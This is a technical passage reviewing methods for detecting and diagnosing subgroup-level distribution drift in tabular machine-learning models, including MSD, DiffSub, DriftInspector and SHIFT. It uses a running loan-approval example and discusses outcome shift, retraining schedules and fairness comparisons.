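The experiments used ten datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey, with up to 14 attributes and 5.8 billion possible subgroups. Five compared Californians with different outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000, and five compared pairs of US states. For each dataset, Němeček and colleagues took samples of increasing size, starting at 1,000 rows, and repeated the calculation with five random seeds. The MSD approached its full-data value about as fast as MMD and much faster than the Wasserstein distances. The solver almost always found the best subgroup within ten minutes. The 13 exceptions were runs on three datasets with many rows and attributes.

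An overall distance can fail to show how much a subgroup differs. For both Hawaii against Maine and Mississippi against New Hampshire, the Wasserstein distances and MMD were between 0.15 and 0.2, but the MSD was about 0.7 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. A difference of 0.7 means that the subgroup makes up at least 70% of one state's rows, so the example shows that MSD can distinguish large demographic differences but doesn't show that it can find a small subgroup. None of the ten datasets compares the same population at two dates.

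*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source implementation of MSD. One mode takes two tables with the same columns and returns the subgroup whose share differs most between them, so a team could pass in its reference and current samples directly. In an artificial example of approvals, every race and every age group has the same approval rate, but the tool finds that young people of one race are at a disadvantage, with an MSD of 0.11. The software drops incomplete rows first, so if a fault left one broker's incomes blank, the search would exclude the rows the team needs to examine.

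### DiffSub

Xu and Vreeken's DiffSub looks for a subgroup in which a chosen target differs between two populations. To use it for drift, a team could treat the reference and current samples as the populations, income as the target, and the other columns as the features that describe subgroups. DiffSub would then look for income shifts within a subgroup, which MSD doesn't measure. Xu and Vreeken did not test this use. In their experiments, they compared groups such as men and women, or treated and untreated patients.

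The method maximises

generality × difference − λ · dependence

The difference can be any measure of the gap between the target's two distributions within the subgroup, including the Wasserstein distance. Xu and Vreeken use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so DiffSub in this form may not distinguish a large shift from a much larger one.

Generality is higher for larger subgroups. It is the geometric mean of the subgroup's shares in the two samples, raised to a power γ, so it equals πᵞ if the share is fixed at π. With γ = 1, λ = 0 and the EMD as the difference, the score would be π times the subgroup's EMD, which is the diluted population figure if no other subgroup has changed. A smaller γ undoes most of the dilution. With γ = 0.2, a 5% subgroup keeps 55% of its difference instead of 5%. In simulations, DiffSub performed steadily with γ between 0.1 and 0.3. It did worse with large values and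 with γ = 0, which ignores size and so lets tiny subgroups score highly on large chance differences.

Dependence measures how strongly the target still varies with the other features inside the subgroup. Suppose a candidate subgroup is applicants under 40, who include students earning 15 thousand and managers earning 80 thousand. If managers become more common, the subgroup's income distribution changes although neither students nor managers earn more. The penalty on dependence steers the search towards subgroups whose members have similar expected incomes, so that a change in the mix of members affects the distribution less. For numerical targets, DiffSub estimates dependence from averages alone, so it can miss features that affect only the spread.

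DiffSub produces a rule such as "age 36 to 63 and cholesterol above 235". It learns the limits without binning the features first. Early in the search, a row near a limit counts as a partial member, so the algorithm can calculate whether moving the limit slightly would raise the score. It then sharpens the limits until each row is either in or out, and drops conditions that don't help. This search is more flexible than integer programming over fixed bins, but it can settle on a good subgroup without proving that it is the best one.

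In simulations with a known subgroup, DiffSub recovered it more accurately than ordinary subgroup search did, and it stayed accurate as Xu and Vreeken added irrelevant features. The subgroup always contained 30% of the rows. A shift in a subgroup that large is often visible in the drift measured over the whole population, so the simulations provide little evidence about how well DiffSub finds subgroups of 5% or 1%.

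Two examples suggest that DiffSub can find useful subgroups in real data. In COVID-19 data from two New York hospitals, it found a subgroup of diabetic patients in which men died much more often than women. The subgroup's overall mortality was not especially high, so a search for high overall mortality would have missed it. In census data, DiffSub found a subgroup of people with substantial capital gains for whom one model had an error rate of 20% and another had 3%. An experiment on treatment effects also supports the dependence penalty, since the error in the estimated effects was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it.

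DiffSub takes about two minutes with 10,000 rows and five features. The time grows with the square of the number of rows, so 100,000 rows would take over three hours and a million would take about two weeks. A team would have to repeat the search for each monitored column and would normally have to sample its rows first. In a sample of 10,000, a 1% subgroup has only about 100 rows across both periods.

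The method returns one subgroup at a time, and Xu and Vreeken advise treating it as a hypothesis. Some subgroup will always score best, even without drift. In *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in a related search by shuffling the outcomes among the rows and rerunning the entire search on each shuffled copy. The scores on these copies show how well a subgroup can score by chance alone. The team checking for drift would instead shuffle the labels that mark each row as reference or current. With 99 shuffled copies of 10,000 rows, this would take over three hours for one column.

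Al Rahwanji and colleagues compute p-values from the scores by assuming a normal distribution. Counting how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the original is safer, because the best score from a long search is often not normally distributed. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) cites earlier work that recommends caution with such p-values in any case, since some random subsets will always show large effects. Testing the subgroup on a fresh sample is a better check.

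### Explanations that respect groups

Another line of work describes how one sample could turn into the other. Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, study explanations that divide the old rows into clusters and move each cluster's rows by the same amount, for instance by adding five years to their ages. They judge an explanation by the percentage of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance it removes.

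The paper's main example uses census data to compare low earners with high earners, rather than two time periods. An ordinary explanation removed 87% of the squared distance overall but only 73.6% among women. Part of the overall reduction came from turning a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one. The EMD pairs sorted values, so it can also match values from different groups.

Stein and colleagues therefore optimise the explanation for the group it fits worst. In the example, this raised the figure for women to 81.8% and lowered the overall figure only to 86.6%. Because the measure squares the distance, these percentages are higher than they would be for the distance itself. Removing 87% of the squared distance reduces the distance by about 64%.

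In the full experiments, the gap was often wider.

| Dataset and explanation | Squared distance removed overall | Removed in the worst-fitting group |
|---|---|---|
| Census, ordinary | 24.9% | 6.1% |
| Census, group-aware | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 85.4% | 53.3% |
| Breast cancer, group-aware | 84.5% | 73.2% |

The ordinary explanation for the census data described almost none of the change in one group. But the group-based method needs the groups as input, and Stein and colleagues found it sensitive to how they chose them. It can help a team describe how a subgroup has drifted once they know that it has, but it can't find that subgroup for them.

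### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD within named subgroups | How far each feature moved in each subgroup | Subgroups not on the list | Hundreds of rows per subgroup, and correction for many comparisons |
| Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy | The combination of attributes whose share changed most | Distance moved, and most shifts in small subgroups | Binning, and up to ten minutes or more of solver time |
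| DiffSub | A rule for a subgroup in which one chosen feature changed | Other affected subgroups, until further runs | Time that grows with the square of the number of rows |
| Group-aware explanation | A description of the change that fits every named group | Groups not on the list | Choosing the groups and fitting the explanation |

If the table records the broker, the EMD within each broker's applications would find the lender's household-income error most reliably and with the least computation. It is also measured in thousands a year, so an analyst can see at once that a rise of 30 thousand is too large to be genuine. MSD is better suited to a change in who applies, such as a surge of young northern applicants, whose incomes might be unchanged. DiffSub could in principle find the broker without a list, but nobody has shown that it works for a 5% subgroup in drift data.

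A team can reasonably check the named subgroups on every scheduled run and keep the wider searches for occasional audits, or for cases where a joint test raises an alarm that no single column explains. If a search finds a shifted subgroup and fresh rows confirm the shift, the team can add that subgroup to the named list. Each later check then takes one more comparison per column instead of another search through millions of combinations.

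## Whether a subgroup's drift harms the model's predictions

After confirming that a subgroup has shifted, a team still has to check whether the model now predicts worse for the people in it. The EMD doesn't measure this, even when computed within the subgroup, because it doesn't depend on how the model uses the values. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment for everyone who earns more than 30 thousand a year. If incomes in one region rise from 50 to 60 thousand, the region's EMD is 10 thousand, but none of the predictions change. The model's accuracy there changes only if people earning 60 thousand repay at a different rate from people earning 50 thousand. A rise from 28 to 32 thousand has an EMD of only 4 thousand, but it reverses the prediction for every affected applicant.

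A drifting column may also have nothing to do with a loss of accuracy. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, accuracy fell by 5.4% after two features shifted. The second feature was not used by the model and had no effect on the outcome, but one-column KS tests flagged both features.

Outcome shift can also harm predictions without any feature drift. The broker that switched to household income causes both feature drift, because reported incomes rise, and outcome shift. An income of 65 thousand on the broker's forms used to mean one person earning 65 thousand, but now it often means a couple in which the applicant earns 35 thousand. If repayment depends on the applicant's own income, the model will be too optimistic about these applicants.

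### How much of the harm comes from outcome shift

The change in a model's error rate splits into a part from each kind of shift. Write Z₀(x) for the model's error rate on applicants with features x under the old relationship between features and label, and Z₁(x) for its error rate under the new one. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the reference and current applicants. Then

change in error rate = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

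The first part is the effect of having different applicants, and the second is the effect of outcome shift. In the earlier example, the model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed go from 10% to 50% of applicants, the first part is a 6 percentage point drop in accuracy. If a recession also raises the error rate among the self-employed from 20% to 30%, the second part is a further drop of 5 points.

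In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a similar split to study why models lose accuracy on real tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census data and traffic records. They trained models on one population, such as the residents of one state, and tested them on another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations, and outcome shift was the main cause in most of these pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87% as the share).

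Missing columns may explain outcome shift. A model trained to predict incomes in California had an accuracy of 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and outcome shift accounted for 89% of the drop. Adding a column on people's ability to speak English reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. An outcome shift in the recorded columns can therefore be a feature shift in a column that nobody recorded, and collecting that column may help more than retraining.

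This evidence is weaker for drift over time than for differences between places. WhyShift mostly compares states or cities. Only one of its seven main examples compares dates, on public health insurance in 2010 and 2017. The loss there was 6.4 points, and outcome shift accounted for only 13% of it.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, later analysed 7,650 pairs from three census datasets and again found that outcome shift is more common than feature shift in tabular data. This is not an independent confirmation, because the two studies share authors and much of their data. In image data, feature shifts dominate, probably because a picture usually contains everything needed to label it. The later study also found that even a few labelled rows from the new population can help a great deal, so a lender should probably get early outcomes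 for a small sample of recent loans if it can.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a way to find where the outcome has shifted:

1. Weight the rows so that both populations have the same mix of features, using only the kinds of people who appear in both.
2. Fit one prediction model to each population.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts how much the two models disagree, and pick out the leaves with the largest disagreement.

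For California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college graduates who worked at least 34.5 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The method does not test whether the disagreement is larger than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues present the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

### Labels that change while the features stay the same

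*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) measures outcome shift with two classifiers that predict whether a row comes from the reference or the current sample. The first uses only the features, and the second also uses the label. If the second predicts better, the relationship between the features and the label must have changed.

The measure is the difference between the two classifiers' cross-entropies on held-out rows. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a classifier gave to the correct answer. A classifier that can only guess between two equally large samples has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and a perfect one has 0.

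Suppose the features fully determine the label in each sample. The features have not changed, but every label has changed in a region with 22% of the rows. The first classifier does no better than chance, so its cross-entropy is 0.693. The second is always right inside the region but does no better than chance outside it, so its cross-entropy is 0.78 × 0.693 = 0.541. The difference is 0.152, and dividing it by 0.693 gives 22%, the share of rows whose labels changed.

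Oda ran an experiment of this kind on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting forest type. Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused forest types in a region with 22% of the data. Every monitor of the inputs, including MMD, read zero, while the two-classifier measure was nine standard errors above zero. Since no feature value changed, the EMD of every feature would also have been zero, both in the region and overall.

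In a wider comparison of 202 pairs of datasets, Oda checked whether ten measures could separate outcome shifts from pure feature shifts. The two-classifier measure had a ROC-AUC of 1. MMD and a sliced Wasserstein distance both had a ROC-AUC of 0, which means that every pure feature shift had a higher distance than every outcome shift. A team that used either distance to decide which shifts to investigate first would have looked at the outcome shifts last.

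The measure has two weaknesses for subgroup monitoring. It too is diluted, because it is proportional to the share of rows whose labels have changed. If every label in a 1% subgroup changes, it can reach only 0.007. It also has little room to rise when the features have shifted a lot, because the first classifier may already be able to tell old rows from new ones without the label. A low reading is then inconclusive, and Oda recommends deferring a decision.

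### DriftInspector

DriftInspector checks the model's performance in every subgroup of reasonable size. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, describe it in four steps:

1. During training, list every combination of attribute values that covers at least a minimum share of the rows, such as 1%. "Female, under 36, private sector" is one such combination. Numerical features need to be in bins.
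2. Work out which subgroups each new row belongs to.
3. Once labels arrive, count the correct and incorrect predictions in each subgroup, in a reference window and in the current one.
4. Compute a t-statistic for the change in each subgroup and report drift if any of them exceeds 5.

The first step is feasible because adding a condition can never make a subgroup larger. If northern students make up less than 1% of the rows, the search can skip every narrower group of northern students.

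The second step multiplies two matrices. The first has a row for each applicant and a column for each attribute value, with a 1 wherever the applicant has that value. The second describes the subgroups. A subgroup with three conditions has 1/3 in each of the three matching columns and 0 elsewhere. The product is the fraction of a subgroup's conditions that each applicant meets, and rounding down leaves a 1 only for applicants who meet all of them. Most entries in both matrices are zero, so the computation is fast. Running other detectors on each subgroup separately took at least 100 times as long.

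For the t-statistic, let a be the number of correct predictions in a subgroup and b the number of incorrect ones. The estimated accuracy μ and its variance ν are

μ = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2)

ν = (a + 1)(b + 1)/((a + b + 2)² · (a + b + 3))

and with R for the reference window and C for the current one,

t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(ν_R + ν_C)

A limit of 5 is much stricter than the usual 2 or so, but it is needed because there are so many subgroups. Adult, a public census dataset, has 192,099 subgroups with at least 1% of the rows. If t is roughly normal, a limit of 2 would flag about 8,700 of them by chance. With a limit of 5, the expected number is about 0.1.

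The strict limit makes small subgroups hard to monitor. In the Adult experiments, each window had about 4,070 rows, so a 1% subgroup had about 41. If the model is right for 37 of the 41 in the reference window and 25 of the 41 in the current one, its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 61%, but t is only 3.2, too low to trigger an alarm.

In each Adult experiment, Giobergia and colleagues picked a subgroup at random and gradually flipped labels within it, without changing the features. They compared DriftInspector with seven detectors that track the model's performance on all rows together. DDM (the Drift Detection Method), which detects rises in the overall error rate, was the best of the seven on Adult.

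| Data and detector | Drifts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Adult, DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces), DriftInspector | 1.8% | 0% |
| CelebA, DDM | 12.1% | 6.7% |

The figures are averages over subgroups of many sizes. All the methods did well once the affected subgroup made up about 10% of the rows, so DriftInspector's advantage comes from smaller subgroups. Flipping labels is also a drastic change, and a drop of a few points in a subgroup's repayment rate would be much harder to detect.

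DriftInspector is less reliable at identifying the affected subgroup than at detecting drift. In one CelebA experiment, the drift affected a subgroup defined by four attributes and containing 7.5% of the images. That subgroup ranked 17th, and many of those ranked above it were narrower versions of it. An analyst who read only the top of the list would have underestimated how many images were affected.

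DriftInspector also raised false alarms in 45% of the runs without drift on a synthetic dataset of faulty digital displays. No detector in the comparison did much better than chance on that dataset, so it may be too noisy for any of them.

### SHIFT

SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, tests whether the model's predictions have worsened for any subgroup, then looks for the features that explain the decline. A domain expert first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance. With a minimum of 5% and a tolerance of 0.05, SHIFT looks for a subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the rows in each sample and whose error rate has risen by more than five percentage points.

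The first stage applies the two-part split within subgroups and tests each part separately. One null hypothesis is that covariate shift has not caused a loss above the tolerance in any large enough subgroup, and the other is that outcome shift has not. The two kinds of shift may harm different people, and a single test of the total loss would not distinguish between them.

SHIFT uses half of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other half to test it, so the subgroups aren't listed in advance. For outcome shift, it fits models that predict each applicant's old and new error rates, then selects everyone whose predicted error rate has risen by more than the tolerance. For covariate shift, the search is harder because the effect depends on the whole mix of people in the subgroup, so SHIFT tries a grid of possible rules for defining the subgroup.

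If the first stage finds harm, the second stage tests one feature, or one set of features, at a time. The null hypothesis is that a shift in those features alone could account for the harm in every subgroup, so a feature remains a possible explanation when its p-value is high. This reverses the usual reading of a p-value, so with little data nearly every feature may remain a candidate.

The simulations used ten features and 8,000 rows from each population, and only one subgroup shifted. The table shows how often each test detected the shift. The kernel independence test is a general test of whether two variables are related once others are known.

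| Shift within the subgroup | SHIFT | Kernel independence test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Outcome shift | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

SHIFT was clearly the most powerful, although it still missed nearly half of the outcome shifts. It was also better at detecting harm than at identifying the subgroup harmed. Its accuracy in recovering the true subgroup was only 42% in the covariate simulation, where its power was 0.94, and 74% in the outcome simulation. A significant result is therefore good evidence that some subgroup is worse off, but the description of that subgroup is a first guess.

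The first real case is a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Singh and colleagues trained it on census data from Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. SHIFT found harm from both kinds of shift. Accuracy fell by 19.4% in the subgroup with the outcome shift, which made up about half of the Louisiana data. Shifts in demographic features could explain the losses, so they updated the model only for the affected subgroup and only with those features. They compared this with retraining the model for everyone on all the features, and the table gives the ROC-AUC for each.

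| Model | Everyone | Subgroup that the original model served badly | Subgroup that full retraining served badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 | – |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Updated for the affected subgroup | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

Full retraining helped most people but left one subgroup with predictions that ranked people no better than chance, a problem the targeted update avoided. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the subgroup's confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.25 to 0.59 with full retraining and from 0.47 to 0.84 with the targeted update. The targeted update also did better across the whole population, but that difference is within the margin of error.

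In the second case, a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. The number of emergency department visits ranked first as a possible cause of both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues note that this pattern can mean a feature's definition has changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of visits differently. After they corrected the extraction, the covariate test no longer showed significant harm.

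The broker's switch to household income should produce the same pattern, with income as a possible cause of both shifts. The right response is to correct the data. Retraining would fit the model to the error, and its predictions would get worse again as soon as someone fixed the form.

Both of these cases compare places, and the harmed subgroups were large. Neither shows that SHIFT can find a 5% subgroup in real data.

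### Retraining when one region drifts

If the drift is real and harmful, the usual remedy is to retrain the model. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* compares several retraining schedules. A sliding-window schedule retrains on the most recent 1,500 rows after every batch. A global schedule retrains only when one detector finds a rise in the model's overall errors. The cluster-local schedule groups similar rows into several clusters, each with its own detector, and retrains when any detector raises an alarm. The table shows average accuracy on three classification datasets.

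| Model | Never retrained | Sliding window | Global detector | Detector for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.770 | 0.786 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.677 | 0.782 | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.772 |

Sliding-window retraining beat the cluster-local schedule for all 11 classifiers except logistic regression. One of those ten comparisons is unfair because the cluster-local runs on Adult were too slow to include. The advantage of the cluster-local schedule is that it trains on fewer rows, about 3,900 in total with a random forest, against 12,500 for the sliding window. The global detector needed only 1,600, and with XGBoost it also gave better accuracy than the cluster detectors.

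On Adult alone, the cluster-local schedule was slightly ahead of the sliding window for several models. For example, the random forest's accuracy was 0.844 with the cluster-local schedule and 0.841 with the sliding window. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Only the alarms are "cluster-local". When drift in one cluster triggers an alarm, the schedule refits the whole model on the current batch and the previous one. People in unaffected clusters therefore also get a new model trained on little data, and full retraining hurt such people in the Louisiana case. The experiments also created drift by running through the clusters in turn, so most batches came from only one or two clusters, which is a much larger change than drift in one small subgroup.

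All these schedules assume labels arrive soon after each batch. For a lender that waits a year or more to learn who repaid, the compute saved by retraining less often hardly matters.

### Comparing accuracy between subgroups

Lower accuracy in one subgroup does not by itself mean that the model treats it badly. Suppose 95% of salaried applicants repay and 80% of self-employed ones do, and nothing else in the table helps to predict who will. The best possible model predicts repayment for everyone and is right for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. Retraining would not close the gap. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the data differ between subgroups, even an optimal model usually performs unequally across them.

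They suggest weighting the rows before comparing accuracy. Suppose half of the applicants from one region are self-employed, against a tenth of all applicants. With the accuracies above, the model is right for 87.5% of the region's applicants and 93.5% of all applicants. Weighting all applicants so that half are self-employed lowers the overall accuracy to 87.5%, so the region's different mix of applicants explains the whole gap.

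The same method works for one subgroup at two dates. For example, an analyst can weight last year's northern applicants to resemble this year's. If this removes the drop in accuracy, the model has the same error rate as before on each kind of applicant. If a drop remains, outcome shift is the likely cause.

But weighting can also hide a model's avoidable errors. If the model is needlessly inaccurate for self-employed people everywhere, weighting still removes the gap between the region and the population, because the mix of applicants explains that gap. A team could check whether a better model is possible by fitting a separate one to the self-employed and seeing whether it predicts more accurately for them.

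Another difficulty is that rejected applicants have no recorded outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues warn that both ordinary and weighted comparisons may be invalid under this kind of selection unless the team makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works.

### Adding data for the affected subgroup

If a subgroup has too few training rows, a natural remedy is to add rows from elsewhere, preferably from a similar population. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using records of intensive-care patients from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added up to 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

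To judge how similar two hospitals' patients were, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, as the joint tests on features do for old and new rows, but they included the labels as well. The similarity score had no statistically significant correlation with the change in accuracy at any hospital, for either subgroup they report (Black and White patients). Choosing the source with the largest number or share of patients from the subgroup did not work reliably either.

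The samples may have been too small to detect a modest relationship between how similar the data is and whether it helps. Each test set had 400 patients, so a subgroup making up a tenth of it would have 40, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 40 patients has a standard error of about six percentage points. A strong relationship should still have shown up to some degree, so a low drift score between two sources is not enough reason to pool them.

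Adding data could also help most patients and harm some. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other sources raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. A team that checked only overall accuracy would have missed these declines.

The gap between the share of positive cases a model predicts in a subgroup and the true share was a better guide. Tan and colleagues found that subgroups with a larger gap had lower accuracy. Some relationship is unavoidable, because a model that predicts 30% positives in a subgroup where the true share is 10% must be wrong for at least 20% of its members. To calculate the gap from the model's predictions, a lender needs only the subgroup's overall outcome rate, which it may be able to estimate before it has a label for every loan. Adjusting the model's predicted probabilities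 to match observed outcomes can shrink the gap, and Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining this adjustment with added data.

### Alarms worth reading

Monitoring thousands of subgroups can produce more alarms than anyone will read. Singh and colleagues warn that alarms for negligible shifts cause alarm fatigue, where people stop responding even to important alarms. SHIFT's minimum subgroup size and tolerance are meant to prevent this.

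DriftInspector sets a minimum subgroup size but no minimum change in performance, so it becomes too sensitive as the windows grow. With 100,000 rows from a subgroup in each window, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% gives a t-statistic of about 7, well above the limit of 5. A lender would rarely want to investigate a one-point drop. Requiring a minimum change of, for instance, three points would remove such alarms, as it would with the EMD.

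The team should base these limits on how much errors would harm the people concerned. A three-point drop may be tolerable for a model that decides who receives a marketing letter but unacceptable for one that decides which patients get follow-up care. The team should also set the limits before looking at the results, or it will be tempted to loosen them until the alarms stop.
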